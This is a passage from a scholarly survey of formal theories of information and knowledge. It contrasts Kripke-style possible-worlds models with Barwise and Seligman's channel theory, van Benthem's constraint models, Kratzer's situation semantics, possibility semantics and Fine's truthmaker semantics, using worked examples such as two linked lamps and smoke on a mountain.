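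Possible-worlds theorists can represent some of these differences without circular sets. A paper also called *Common Knowledge* connects Barwise's circular model to neighbourhood semantics, a form of modal logic in which each world comes with a family of sets of worlds, one for each thing the agent knows there. An agent can then know *A* and know *B* without knowing "*A* and *B*", and so can know each level without knowing the whole list. The theorist has to list what each agent knows at each world, whereas the description of e shows that Ann and Ben have common knowledge because they are looking at the same lamp and at each other.

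## Local views and global states, 1985 to 2011

The shared situation that explains what Ann and Ben know about the lit lamp leaves out the cellar. In a Kripke model, the theorist instead starts with complete states of the whole house and works out which ones each person can rule out. According to Naderian (2022), in *Situation Theory and Channel theory as a Unified Framework for Imperfect Information*, Barwise thought that Kripke's semantics therefore takes a "God's eye view". Naderian cites *Imperfect information flow* (1993), by Barwise and the logician Jerry Seligman. Its abstract describes a model that allows for imperfect information flow but does not mention Kripke, so the attribution of this wording to Barwise rests on Naderian.

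Naderian adds that Kripke's semantics assumes a single state space, the set of all global states, for the entire system. A global state is the complete state of a whole system, and a local state is the state of one part or agent within it. The two-lamp model does have a single state space, but it is less clear whether this is a fault, or whether situation theorists can do without one. When Barwise and Seligman worked out their own theory in detail, they criticised its first version using the phrase "God's eye".

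### Smoke on the mountain

In *Information Flow* (1997), Barwise and Seligman asked how one thing can carry information about another when nothing need travel between them. In their main example, Judith, a climber, falls on a mountainside at dusk and signals SOS with her flashlight. Miranda, a hiker, sees the flashes and phones for help, and a helicopter flies to the right part of the mountain. Van Benthem points out in *Information as Correlation vs. Information as Range* (2005) that classical Indian logic had a similar example, in which there is smoke on the mountain, and smoke means fire, so there is fire on the mountain. The observer at the foot of the mountain draws a conclusion about the top, whereas an inference about Socrates and mortality concerns one man throughout.

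Barwise and Seligman's definitions apply to the smoke as follows. A classification consists of some particular things, called tokens, some types, and a relation that settles which tokens are of which types. Suppose that we have records for three days:

| Day | View from the foot | Mountain top |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | smoke | fire |
| Tuesday | clear | fire |
| Wednesday | clear | no fire |

One classification has the three views as tokens and "smoke" and "clear" as types. Another has the mountain top on each day as tokens and "fire" and "no fire" as types. A third has the whole scene on each day as tokens, including the top, the foot and the air between them. Its types include "smoke visible from the foot" and "fire at the top".

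An infomorphism relates a part to a whole by means of two functions that run in opposite directions. Let f↓ take each day's whole scene to that day's view, and let f↑ take each type of view to the matching type of scene, so that "smoke" goes to "smoke visible from the foot". The pair is an infomorphism if, for every scene c and every type of view α,

f↓(c) is of type α if and only if c is of type f↑(α).

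A second infomorphism connects the mountain tops with the scenes in the same way. Barwise and Seligman call a family of infomorphisms into the same whole a channel, and the classification of that whole the channel's core. The tokens of the core are larger situations, each containing both a view and a mountain top.

Monday's view carries the information that there is a fire on Monday's mountain top if both belong to the same scene and every scene in the core with visible smoke also has a fire at the top. It follows that the information is true:

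1. Monday's view is of type "smoke".
2. By the condition on infomorphisms, Monday's scene is of type "smoke visible from the foot".
3. Every scene of that type is of type "fire at the top", so Monday's scene is too.
4. By the condition on the second infomorphism, Monday's mountain top is of type "fire".

The three views and three mountain tops make nine pairs, but in only three do the view and the top come from the same scene. The rule "If there is smoke in the view, there is fire on the top" is false when Monday's view is paired with Wednesday's top. Barwise and Seligman count the connected pairs as normal and do not require the rule to hold of the others. Similarly, a photograph carries information about one person and not another because taking the photograph connected it to that person.

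Channels can also be combined. If the observer phones the village, a second channel connects the view with the phone call, and the combined channel has larger wholes that include the top, the view and the call. Barwise and Seligman show that the villagers' information about the fire follows from this construction, and so derive Dretske's principle that information passes along a chain. Dretske insisted that a signal must make what it indicates certain, because otherwise errors would accumulate along the chain. If each copy of a message had a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that a hundred copies in a row were all right would be about 37 percent.

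Like possible-worlds semantics, the definition has trouble with necessary truths. Every scene is of the type "fire or no fire at the top", so every view carries that information, including the clear view on Tuesday. Barwise and Seligman acknowledge that their definition does not exclude types that hold of everything. Dretske's definition does, because it requires that what a signal indicates be less than certain without the signal. But then no signal can carry the information that there are infinitely many prime numbers, since this was already certain. Under Barwise and Seligman's definition every signal carries it, so neither definition distinguishes the books from which people learn this theorem from any other signal.

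### Accidents and exceptions

Barwise and Seligman vary the story of Judith to distinguish regularities from coincidences. Moonlight reflected from a waterfall happens to look like an SOS. Over several months, hikers report the flashes, and each time rescuers find a climber in trouble. Barwise and Seligman hold that the flashes carry no information about the climbers, no matter how often the two coincide.

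Their definition gives this result only if the core contains suitable tokens. If it contains only the occasions from those months, every scene with flashes is a scene with a climber in trouble, so the flashes count as carrying that information. The theorist can avoid this by adding occasions that never happened, on which the waterfall flashes and nobody is hurt. Barwise and Seligman allow such idealised tokens but leave the choice to the theorist. In 1983 Barwise and Perry took the difference between a constraint and an accident for granted. Channel theory explains it with occasions that never happened, which serve much the same purpose as possible worlds.

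The choice of tokens also determines how the theory treats exceptions. Barwise and Seligman describe a circuit in one of their homes, where two switches control a bulb and a slider sets its brightness. They represent each state of the circuit by four numbers: r₁ for the brightness of the bulb, r₂ and r₃ for the switches (1 for up, 0 for down), and r₄ for the position of the slider between 0 and 1. A state is possible only if

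r₁ = |r₂ − r₃| × (3r₄ + 1)/4.

The bulb is off when the two switches are in the same position. When they are in opposite positions, the bulb is on, and the slider sets its brightness from a quarter of full at the bottom to full at the top. Someone who finds the bulb off and one switch up therefore has the information that the other switch is up too.

To allow for the power being off, Barwise and Seligman add a fifth number r₅, which is 1 when there is power and 0 when there is not, and multiply the right-hand side by it. The new state space includes a state with the bulb off, one switch up and the other down. So relative to the finer channel, the dark bulb no longer carries information about the second switch, even when the power is on.

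Barwise and Seligman conclude that whether a signal carries information depends on the channel, and they use this to explain a puzzle about ordinary reasoning. Most people accept that if the flashlight's switch is on, the bulb is lit, but deny that if the switch is on and the battery is dead, the bulb is lit. In classical logic, the second claim follows from the first. On Barwise and Seligman's account, mentioning the battery makes people move to a finer channel, where the first claim is not true either. People can therefore reject the second claim without giving up classical logic. The account does not settle which channel to use when judging whether somebody knows something. For example, Ann would ordinarily claim to know the position of the second switch without having checked for a power cut.

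### Reasoning from the control room

Monday's view carries information about the fire only if the core has the right regularities. Barwise and Seligman's first definition uses all of the core's regularities, and they say that it "gives a God's eye analysis of information flow". People seldom know every regularity of a system. They rely on rules of thumb, some of which have exceptions, and they never notice some of the other regularities.

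Barwise and Seligman use local logics to describe people whose rules may have exceptions or leave out some regularities. A local logic consists of a classification, a set of constraints, and a set of normal tokens that satisfy all those constraints. The logic is unsound if some tokens are not normal, and incomplete if it lacks a constraint that all the normal tokens satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an air traffic controller who has only ever worked with one brand of radar monitor. Some of the controller's rules may be false of other brands, and the controller may know nothing about regularities involving the monitor's electronics.

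Barwise and Seligman study how such logics arise when someone reasons about one part of a system from another. An engineer in a nuclear power station sees the dials in the control room and has to draw conclusions about the reactor's core. Suppose that the engineer knows every regularity of the dials. The reasoning has two steps:

1. From the control room to the whole station. This step is safe, because whatever is true of every control room is true of the control room in every station. But the engineer may miss regularities that involve other parts of the station.
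2. From the whole station to the reactor core. The conclusions are reliable for any core that belongs to a station of this kind. They may be false of a core that is not connected to such a control room.

The engineer gets rules about reactor cores that may be incomplete and unsound. Barwise and Seligman prove that every local logic can arise in this way from some two-part channel. So a theorist can treat any limited and fallible set of rules as the result of reasoning about one thing through another.

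This describes the engineer better, but the theorist still needs a description of the whole station, which is much smaller than the universe, because the engineer's rules are reliable only for connected parts. Barwise and Seligman stress that state spaces usually apply to a small part of the world for a limited time, such as a gas in a laboratory for a few hours, whereas philosophers usually take possible worlds to include everything. They make an exception for Stalnaker, whose worlds can be read as possible states of this world. They could have made another for Hintikka, whose worlds settle only what the chosen language can express. In practice, both theories describe a limited system from the outside.

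### Worlds made of local states

Computer scientists who used Kripke models in the 1980s had a reason to start with the parts of a world. The designers of a network know what each of its machines can store and how that machine responds to messages, so they can construct the worlds from the machines.

In what Fagin and colleagues call an interpreted system, each agent has a local state at each moment, which contains everything the agent has to go on. A global state is a list with one local state for each agent and one for the environment, which covers anything relevant that belongs to no agent, such as messages in transit. A run is a possible history of the system, and it assigns a global state to each moment. The system is a set of runs, and a valuation settles which basic sentences are true at each moment of each run. Then:

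An agent knows *A* at a moment in a run if and only if *A* is true at every moment, in any run, at which the agent has the same local state.

The local states determine the accessibility relation, so the theorist does not have to stipulate it. Sharing a local state is reflexive, transitive and Euclidean, as theorists of knowledge usually require.

Suppose a sender has to transmit a single digit, 0 or 1, over an unreliable line. The sender keeps sending the digit until it receives an acknowledgement, and the receiver starts sending acknowledgements once the digit arrives. If we leave out the environment, the system can be in six global states:

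| Sender's local state | Receiver's local state |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing received |
| 1 | nothing received |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0, acknowledged | 0 |
| 1, acknowledged | 1 |

At first the receiver's state is "nothing received", which occurs with both digits, so the receiver does not know the digit. Once its state is 0, it knows that the digit is 0. The sender's state is still 0, which is possible whether the receiver's state is "nothing received" or 0, so the sender does not know whether the message got through. When the acknowledgement arrives, only one row fits the sender's state, so the sender knows that the receiver knows the digit. But the receiver's state 0 occurs in two rows, so the receiver does not know that the sender knows this. Ann and Ben likewise could not reach common knowledge by exchanging confirmations over the failing telephone line.

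The designer uses this table to work out what each local state guarantees, but neither program stores it or reasons about it. This is a good reply to the God's-eye charge when somebody has designed the system, since the designer is entitled to a view of the whole. It is less convincing for Ann and Ben, because nobody listed in advance everything that might happen in their house. The definition of knowledge still makes every agent logically omniscient, so the receiver counts as knowing Euclid's theorem before any message arrives.

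### Gaps in the state space

Van Benthem's 2005 paper uses the same kind of list for situations. In a constraint model, each situation can be in various local states, and a global state assigns one local state to every situation. The theorist selects the global states that can actually occur, and this set is the constraint. If the hall lamp and the cellar lamp each count as a small situation, their global states are the four worlds w1 to w4.

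If all four are possible, neither lamp carries any information about the other, because each state of the hall lamp occurs with both states of the cellar lamp. Now suppose that the wiring rules out w2, where the hall lamp is lit and the cellar lamp is dark. Three global states remain:

| Observation | Global states that fit | Information about the other lamp |
|---|---|---|
| hall lamp lit | w1 | the cellar lamp is lit |
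| hall lamp dark | w3, w4 | none |
| cellar lamp lit | w1, w3 | none |
| cellar lamp dark | w4 | the hall lamp is dark |

If the wiring rules out w3 as well, the state of each lamp determines the state of the other. Van Benthem says that the more gaps there are in the state space, the more information there is in the system. A regularity therefore involves more than one occasion. The hall lamp and the cellar lamp are not connected just because both are lit this evening, since w1 belongs to the state space whether or not w2 does.

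Van Benthem introduces an operator for what a situation settles. Writing [hall]*A* for "the state of the hall lamp settles that *A*", the rule is:

[hall]*A* is true at a global state s if and only if *A* is true at every possible global state in which the hall lamp is in the same state as in s.

This is the rule for an agent's knowledge in an interpreted system, except that a lamp takes the place of the agent. Once w2 is removed, [hall]*q* is true at w1, where *q* is again the statement that the cellar lamp is lit.

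Conversely, van Benthem shows that a theorist can turn any Kripke model in which agents know what they know and do not know into an equivalent model made of lists. An agent's local state at a world is the set of worlds the agent cannot tell apart from it. In the original model of the two lamps, w1 becomes a list consisting of {w1, w2} for Ann and {w1, w3} for Ben, and each of the other worlds becomes a different list. So the charge that Kripke models start with the whole concerns how the theorist presents them, because starting with the parts gives the same results for knowledge of this kind. To describe false belief, the theorist has to add a further relation, because the actual moment is always among those at which the agent has the same local state.

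Gaps also affect the order in which things can change. Suppose both lamps are dark (w4) and we want to light both (w1), one at a time. With w2 missing, we can light the cellar lamp first and go through w3, but we cannot light the hall lamp first. In standard first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some", variables have no such dependence, and we can change the values of x and y in either order. Van Benthem shows that the logic of variables that may depend on one another is decidable, meaning a program can always determine whether a sentence is valid. Standard first-order logic is undecidable, and he attributes this partly to the assumption that values can change in any order.

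### Carrying information and having it

Possible-worlds theorists and situation theorists often use "information" differently. Van Benthem and Martinez (2007), in *The Stories of Logic and Information*, distinguish information as range, meaning the possibilities that an agent's information leaves open, from information as correlation, meaning what one situation indicates about another. They consider the two compatible but doubt that a single notion of information lies behind them. In van Benthem's example, a dot on a radar screen carries the information that a plane is approaching whether or not anyone looks at the screen, which is separate from whether an observer has that information.

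Van Benthem represents both by adding an accessibility relation for an observer to a constraint model. Suppose the global states are w1, w3 and w4, the actual one is w1, and Ann has not yet looked at either lamp. Her range contains all three states. The hall lamp settles that the cellar lamp is lit, so [hall]*q* is true, but Ann does not know *q*. She does not even know that the hall lamp settles it, because [hall]*q* is false at w3 and w4. Once she sees that the hall lamp is lit, only w1 remains in her range and she knows *q*.

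Ann does, however, know from the start that if the hall lamp is lit, so is the cellar lamp, because this is true in all three states. In the model she therefore has the sensitivity to the wiring that Barwise and Perry called attunement. Suppose a visitor sees the lit hall lamp but knows nothing of the wiring. If we put w2 back to represent the visitor's ignorance, the state of the hall lamp no longer settles the state of the cellar lamp for anyone. To keep the information in the house while the visitor lacks it, we have to include the wiring in the global states, as in the model with seven worlds. Then the hall lamp and the wiring together settle that the cellar lamp is lit, but the hall lamp alone does not. This works, but it changes what carries the information, which Barwise and Perry had said was the scene in the hall, relative to a constraint.

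Alternatively, as van Benthem also suggests, we can treat Ann herself as part of the system. She then has the information that the hall lamp is lit when her local state occurs only in global states where the lamp is lit. On this account, an agent has information in the same sense that other parts of the system carry it.

David Israel and John Perry's mousetrap example shows why the definition of knowledge for interpreted systems is not quite enough. When a mouse steps on the trap's plate, the plate moves. If only mice are heavy enough and likely to step there, this movement carries the information that a mouse is on the plate. It also releases a bar, which comes down where the mouse is. If the bar has rusted in place, the plate's movement still carries the same information, but the information makes no difference to what the trap does. By the definition, both the working trap and the rusted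 one know that there is a mouse.

The working trap differs in that its parts connect the signal with a response that suits what the signal indicates. Barwise and Perry's notion of attunement includes such a response. Neither ranges nor gaps in a state space represent this connection, although a theorist could add it by describing how local states cause actions. Still, few people would say that the working trap has information in the sense that Ann does, partly because the trap can use the plate's movement for only one thing. Ann can use what she sees to decide whether to go downstairs, to answer Ben's question, or to work out the wiring.

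### When local views do not fit together

So far, every local view has been a view of some global state. In 2001 the computer scientists Chiara Ghidini and Fausto Giunchiglia proposed a semantics that instead describes the local views on their own. Each view has its own language and its own models, called local models, and a compatibility relation specifies which local models can go together.

Van Benthem discusses a similar case, in which two people look at a table from neighbouring sides. The table has nine positions in three rows of three, and each position may hold a block. The observer on the right sees whether each row contains at least one block, and the observer in front sees the same for each column. Neither can see how far away a block is. Suppose the observer on the right sees no block in the first row and blocks in the other two, while the observer in front sees blocks in all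 three columns. Then 25 arrangements of blocks are consistent with both views.

Each observer has eight possible views, which makes 64 pairs. A view with no blocks is compatible only with another view with no blocks, and any two views with blocks are compatible, which leaves 50 pairs. A theorist can state this rule without mentioning the nine positions, and an observer can use it without knowing how the blocks are arranged. The local approach therefore avoids a complete description of the table, but it still describes the observers' views together, because the 50 compatible pairs are a set of global states for the system of two observers.

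Checking three views two at a time is not enough to show that all three are consistent. Suppose Ann sees lamps 1 and 2, Ben sees lamps 2 and 3, and the caretaker sees lamps 1 and 3. Each reports that one of the two lamps they see is lit and the other is dark.

- Ann's and Ben's reports are both true if lamps 1 and 3 are lit and lamp 2 is dark.
- Any other two reports can be true together in the same way.
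- All three cannot be true. If lamp 1 differs from lamp 2, and lamp 2 differs from lamp 3, then lamps 1 and 3 are in the same state, since a lamp has only two.

In the possible-worlds model, the three lamps have eight possible states. Each report that two lamps differ leaves four, any two reports leave two, and all three leave none. The reports still pass Barwise and Perry's test for coherence, because "different, lamp 1, lamp 2; yes" and the two similar items do not answer the same question both yes and no. To rule out the combination, a situation theorist needs the constraint that every lamp is either lit or dark and never both.

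If all three people looked on the same evening, at least one of them made a mistake, and they could find it by comparing notes on which lamps were lit. The reports are harder to explain if only one person looks each evening. Suppose that over many evenings each person always finds a lit lamp and a dark one, and that each lamp is lit half the times that any given person looks at it. Ann and Ben then agree about how often lamp 2 is lit, and the same is true of the other two lamps, so nobody's records contradict anybody else's.

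Yet the records do not come from lamps that are lit or dark each evening regardless of who looks. In each of the eight states, at least one of the three pairs has both lamps lit or both dark. If the observer had been chosen at random, on average at least a third of the observations would have shown two lamps alike. The obvious explanation is that the lamps respond to the observer, perhaps through switches in the doors. A theorist can then describe the system with global states that specify who is looking and which of the two visible lamps is lit. There are six of these, and none of them specifies whether the third lamp is lit.

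In 2011 the computer scientist Samson Abramsky and the game theorist Adam Brandenburger gave a general mathematical treatment of such cases. They used sheaf theory, the mathematics of when local pieces of data fit together into a whole. Their local data are the probabilities of the results of measurements that can be made together, and these probabilities agree wherever two sets of measurements overlap. Sometimes all the local data can be derived from a single probability distribution over lists of results for every measurement. This is possible exactly when the data could come from results that were fixed in advance, whatever else was measured. Quantum mechanics predicts data for which there is no such distribution, and experiments have confirmed predictions of this kind.

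This counts against using worlds in which every question has an answer that does not depend on which other questions someone asks. Possible-worlds theorists can still use worlds that include the choice of measurements, as in the example of the lamps. Situation theorists may find it easier to accept that some measurements have no result on a given occasion, because they already allow a situation to leave questions open. They still have to explain why the answers that do exist follow these probabilities, because the partiality of situations does not.

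## Situations as parts of worlds, 1981 to 2026

Barwise and Perry tried to do without complete worlds, and most logicians of knowledge did without partial situations. Other theorists have kept both. Their theories differ over when a partial state makes a sentence true, and so over whether "*p*" and "*p*, and *q* or not *q*" have the same content. (Here *p* is again the statement that the hall lamp is lit, and *q* the statement that the cellar lamp is lit.)

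### Paula's still life

In *An Investigation of the Lumps of Thought* (1989), Kratzer imagines an evening in 1905 on which Paula paints a still life with apples and bananas. She stops only to make tea, eat some bread, throw away a banana and look for an apple of a particular red. The next day she says that the only thing she did that evening was paint the still life. A pedant replies that she also made tea, which is a fair correction. Another critic, whom Kratzer calls a lunatic, replies that she also painted apples. This is true but doesn't contradict her claim, because painting the apples was part of painting the still life.

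Sets of possible worlds do not capture the difference between the two replies. Paula painted a still life, painted apples and made tea in the actual world, so that world belongs to all three sets. Nor does painting a still life logically imply painting apples, since she could have painted lemons. Kratzer therefore adds the parts of worlds, which she calls possible situations. Each situation belongs to exactly one world, and a world is a situation that is not part of any larger one. A proposition is a set of possible situations, the ones in which it is true. Then:

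A proposition p lumps a proposition q in a world w exactly when p is true in w and every part of w that makes p true also makes q true.

Here are four parts of the world on that evening:

| Situation | Paula painted a still life | Paula painted apples | Paula made tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole evening | true | true | true |
| painting the whole picture | true | true | not true |
| painting the apples | not true | true | not true |
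| making the tea | not true | not true | true |

Wherever "Paula painted a still life" is true, so is "Paula painted apples", so the first proposition lumps the second. It does not lump the proposition about the tea, because the situation of painting the picture does not include the tea. "Paula painted apples" does not lump "Paula painted a still life" either, though it would if the picture had shown only apples. If a neighbour's house burns down, that fact lumps the burning of the kitchen. Whether it lumps the burning of the barn depends on whether the barn was part of the house, which may have no definite answer.

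Kratzer uses lumping to explain how people reason about what would have happened. Suppose the hall lamp is lit and the cellar is dry. "The hall lamp is lit or the cellar is flooded" is then true. On an approach that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman tried in 1947, we work out what would be true if the hall lamp were dark by adding true statements to that supposition and seeing what follows. Adding the "or" statement gives the absurd result that the cellar would be flooded. To prevent this, Kratzer requires anyone who adds a fact to add whatever it lumps as well. No part of the actual world contains a flooded cellar, so the "or" statement is true only in parts where the hall lamp is lit. It therefore lumps "the hall lamp is lit", and we have to leave the "or" statement out because what it lumps contradicts the supposition.

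Unlike Barwise and Perry, Kratzer keeps classical logic, because she defines consequence by truth in whole worlds. Two propositions are logically equivalent if they are true in the same worlds, even if they are true in different situations. She also holds that every natural-language sentence expresses a persistent proposition. If she says "Every tree is laden with apples" about her orchard, Barwise and Perry would say that the sentence is true of the orchard but false of the whole county. Kratzer instead makes the orchard part of the proposition ("every tree in my orchard"), which she counts as true only in situations that contain all the orchard's trees.

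Kratzer's situations cannot simply be regions of space and time. If a person is hungry and tired at the same moment, the smallest region that contains the hunger also contains the tiredness, so each fact would lump the other. Kratzer needs a situation that contains the person and the hunger but not the tiredness. To get one, she tentatively borrows David Armstrong's idea of a "thin" particular, a thing considered apart from its properties. The idea is controversial, and a list of infons can separate hunger from tiredness without it.

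### The butler and the judge

In a story that Kratzer published in 1998 and retells in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a judge tells his butler that he had been ready to kill himself over his debts when an anonymous rich man paid them off. The butler suspects the man was Milford. While the butler is on holiday, the judge falls drunk into a ditch, and a stranger pulls him out and takes him to hospital. The butler comes back without having heard about the accident. A woman in the village says she thinks Milford saved the judge's life, and the butler replies that he suspects so too. The next day, when people are again discussing the accident, someone says, "The butler suspects that Milford saved the judge's life."

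Kratzer thinks that the report "The butler suspected that Milford saved the judge's life" is misleading at best and may be false. Yet in every world that fits the butler's suspicions, Milford saved the judge's life by paying his debts. If the report's truth depended only on whether Milford saved the judge's life in all those worlds, the report would be true without qualification. On Kratzer's account, its truth also depends on which situation the suspicion is about. The villagers are talking about the rescue from the ditch, and the butler has no suspicion about that. Kratzer's example extends to beliefs a point that Barwise and Etchemendy made about statements when they judged a remark about Claire's cards by the game the speaker was watching.

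A possible-worlds theorist could reply, as Soames did about "the murderer", that the context supplies some missing words. The villager then means that Milford saved the judge's life by pulling him out of the ditch, which is not true in all the butler's worlds. This gives the right result, but the theorist can identify the missing words only by working out which rescue the villagers have in mind. The rescue could also be an event in Davidson's sense, so the story supports attaching beliefs to particular parts of the world more strongly than it supports any one theory of what those parts are.

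Verb tenses provide independent evidence for situations. The linguist Wolfgang Klein imagined a witness who tells a court, "There was a book on the table. It was in Russian." The book is presumably still in Russian, but "It is in Russian" would sound wrong here. In Kratzer's version of Klein's explanation, the witness is describing the situation she saw when she looked into the room, and that situation is past. According to the linguist Andrew McKenzie, speakers of Kiowa, a language of Oklahoma, use different forms of "and" depending on whether the clauses it joins are about the same situation.

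### Possibilities that leave things open

The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone proposed in 1981 that logicians replace worlds with partial "possibilities". According to *Algebraic Semantics for Relative Truth, Awareness, and Possibility* (2019), he wanted to allow for vague states, which leave some propositions undetermined. Leaving a proposition undetermined differs from unawareness, where the proposition is missing from someone's view of things altogether.

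Holliday (2024), in *Possibility Semantics*, surveys the theory that grew from this proposal. One possibility refines another if it settles everything that the other settles, in the same way, and perhaps settles more. Every possibility counts as a refinement of itself. The clauses for "not" and "or" are:

- "Not *A*" is true at a possibility if and only if *A* is not true at any refinement of it.
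- "*A* or *B*" is true at a possibility if and only if every refinement of it has a further refinement at which *A* is true or *B* is true.

Let s0 be the possibility that settles only that the hall lamp is lit, and let *q* be "the cellar lamp is lit". One refinement of s0, s1, adds that the cellar lamp is lit, and another, s2, adds that it is dark. At s0, *q* is not true, and neither is "not *q*", because *q* is true at s1. But "*q* or not *q*" is true at s0, because s0 can be refined to s1 or s2, and each makes one half true. Kripke's stages of growing information had the same rule for "not", but an "or" sentence was true at a stage only if one half was true there. Changing the rule for "or" turns intuitionistic logic into classical logic.

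Possibilities can also represent what people in the house learned when the caretaker shouted that at least one lamp was lit. Unlike a single list of items, a single possibility can make "*p* or *q*" true without making either half true, if every way of refining it leads to a possibility that makes one of the halves true.

The theory allows a simpler description of an agent. Kripke's accessibility relation usually leads from a world to many others. In the "functional" models that Holliday includes in the survey, it leads from each possibility to just one, and the agent knows exactly what is true there. For Ann, who has seen only the hall, that possibility is s0. She knows *p* and "*q* or not *q*", but not *q*, just as when her information range was {w1, w2}. Her information is now a single partial state, as Barwise and Perry wanted, but she is still logically omniscient, because whatever follows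 from the truths at a possibility is also true there.

Leaving out a possibility changes what Ann knows, as leaving out a world does in Kripke's models. Holliday assumes that a possibility settles a sentence as true whenever none of its refinements settles that sentence as false. Without s2, s0 would therefore settle that the cellar lamp is lit.

For a model as small as this one, partial possibilities do not change the logic. *Possibility Frames and Forcing for Modal Logic* (2025) explains that any finite model of this kind can be turned into a Kripke model that makes the same sentences valid. Whether the same holds for all of Humberstone's infinite models is an open question. Suppose there is an endless row of lamps, and each possibility settles the state of the first few. Every possibility then has a refinement that settles one more lamp, and none settles them all. This model contains no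 complete worlds, but its logic is still classical, so "*A* or not *A*" remains valid. Holliday also describes logics that possibility models can characterise and possible-worlds models cannot.

*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) uses partial states to model people who have never thought of something, such as a visitor who has no idea that the house has a cellar. The visitor can be aware of coarse states, which settle only whether the hall lamp is on, but unaware of the states that refine them.

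### States with nothing irrelevant in them

A situation in which a sentence is true may contain much that is irrelevant to the sentence, and linguists often need to exclude this extra material. In "Whenever a man saw a donkey, the man greeted the donkey", "the man" and "the donkey" must each fit exactly one thing, so the sentence has to be about situations with one man and one donkey. Kratzer uses a relation she calls exemplification, which holds, roughly, when everything in a situation contributes to the truth of a proposition. A situation containing only three teapots exemplifies "There are three teapots", but one that also contains a pair of scissors does not. Schubert likewise distinguishes a sentence being true in a situation from its characterising the situation, and argues that an account of causes needs characterisation, the stricter relation.

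The British philosopher Kit Fine made a relation of this kind the starting point of his truthmaker semantics, which he developed mainly in the 2010s from an idea that Bas van Fraassen had published in 1969. Fine begins with states, such as the hall lamp's being lit, some of which are parts of others. Any states can combine into a larger one, even if they conflict, so there are also impossible states. A state *exactly verifies* a statement if it makes the statement true and is wholly relevant to its truth. The state in which both lamps are lit does not exactly verify *p*, because the cellar lamp is irrelevant. The main rules are:

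- A state verifies "*A* and *B*" if and only if it combines a state that verifies *A* with a state that verifies *B*.
- A state verifies "*A* or *B*" if and only if it verifies *A* or verifies *B*.
- A state verifies "not *A*" if and only if it falsifies *A*.

The rules for falsifying mirror these. A state falsifies "*A* and *B*" if it falsifies either half, and falsifies "*A* or *B*" if it combines a state that falsifies *A* with one that falsifies *B*.

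Exact verification is not persistent, since adding the cellar lamp to a state that exactly verifies *p* gives a state that does not. Fine can still define ordinary truth. A world is a possible state that contains every state compatible with it, and a statement is true at a world if some part of that world exactly verifies it.

The theories now give different contents to three sentences that are true in the same worlds. The states are s0 (hall lamp lit), s1 (both lamps lit) and s2 (hall lamp lit, cellar lamp dark), and each entry lists the states that make the sentence true, or in Fine's case exactly verify it:

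| Theory | "*p*" | "*p*, and *q* or not *q*" | "*p*, or *p* and *q*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | s1, s2 | s1, s2 | s1, s2 |
| Possibility semantics | s0, s1, s2 | s0, s1, s2 | s0, s1, s2 |
| Kratzer | s0, s1, s2 | s1, s2 | s0, s1, s2 |
| Fine | s0 | s1, s2 | s0, s1 |

In the possible-worlds row, s1 and s2 are the worlds w1 and w2. Possibility semantics has partial states but still gives all three sentences the same content, so a theory needs more than partial states to capture that the longer sentences are partly about the cellar. Kratzer's theory and Fine's both distinguish "*p*" from "*p*, and *q* or not *q*", but only Fine's distinguishes "*p*" from "*p*, or *p* and *q*".

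Kratzer's row assumes that "not *q*" is true only in situations that contain the dark cellar lamp. She calls "not" difficult to treat in a semantics based on situations, and one could instead count "not *q*" as true in every part of a world where the cellar lamp is dark. The sentence "*q* or not *q*" would then be true in the hall scene in w2 but not in w1, which is odd, though the content of the longer sentence would still differ from that of "*p*".

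Barwise and Perry's theory has the unwanted result that anyone who believes that Jim ate an anchovy also believes that Jim ate an anchovy or Fred Lynn plays center field. Fine uses his finer contents to define containment, a stricter relation than consequence. *A* contains *B* if every state that verifies *A* has a part that verifies *B*, and every state that verifies *B* is part of one that verifies *A*. "Jim ate an anchovy" does not contain the longer sentence, because Fred Lynn's playing center field verifies the longer sentence but is not part of any state that verifies "Jim ate an anchovy". A theorist who says that people believe whatever their beliefs contain therefore avoids the unwanted result.

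The same theorist has trouble with easy inferences, for the reason Levesque did in 1984. An impossible state in which the hall lamp is both lit and not lit verifies *p* ("the lamp is lit") and "not *p* or *q*", but no part of it verifies *q*. On this account, then, someone can believe the first two without believing *q*. The philosophers Peter Hawke and Aybüke Özgün have set out six ways of adding knowledge to truthmaker semantics, which lead to different logics. The theory of content alone therefore does not settle which conclusions a person draws.

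### Barwise on impossibilities

In *Information and Impossibilities* (1997), sixteen years after turning away from possible worlds, Barwise proposed informationalism, a theory built on possibilities. He presented it as an elaboration of Stalnaker's view that worlds are ways things might have been, and also drew on Dretske's theory of information.

For Barwise, a state is a way of resolving all the issues that matter to a particular inquiry. A state is impossible if it is incompatible with the available information, and possible otherwise. If the only issues are whether each of the two lamps is on, there are four states. Two become impossible once Ann has seen the hall, and a third when she learns about the wiring. What is possible therefore depends on the inquiry and changes as information grows.

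Barwise, unlike Stalnaker, accepted ways that things could *not* have been. He wanted mathematical truths to carry information, which they cannot do if propositions are sets of possible worlds. Suppose Elwood wants to know whether a large number is prime. His inquiry has two states, one in which the number is prime and one in which it is not. Only one of them is a way things could have been, but both are possible relative to Elwood's information until he finds a proof. The proof is informative because it excludes one of the states.

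This works only if "available" information leaves out some of its own consequences. If Elwood's information includes everything that follows from the axioms he accepts, it excluded the wrong state before he began, and he is omniscient again. If it includes only what he has worked out, then the theory, like awareness sets, describes the result of his reasoning without explaining how he got there. Barwise's proposal improves on treating all mathematical truths as uninformative, but it doesn't measure how far Elwood can reason.

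### Who uses which theory

In linguistics, Kratzer favours the family of theories in which propositions are sets of worlds or of parts of worlds. In her encyclopedia entry, she judges that such sets "provide the right level of abstraction" for most generalisations about meaning, and that linguists seldom need infons. As a founder of the family she is not a neutral judge, but the studies she reviews support her. For example, someone who asks "Who caught anything?" and hears "Jason and Willie did" usually concludes that nobody else did. Kratzer explains this without infons: the hearer takes the answer to be exemplified by the situation the question is about, which therefore contains no other catches. She says that there is no consensus on belief reports, and that it is unclear whether situation semantics has any special advantage there.

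In a retrospective essay on his own work, the logician Hans Kamp separates two ideas in situation semantics. One is that some phrases stand for situations. The other is that a claim can be true, false or neither on the basis of limited information. A theorist can accept either idea without the other, and can use partial situations to interpret the parts of a sentence while counting the whole sentence as either true or false.

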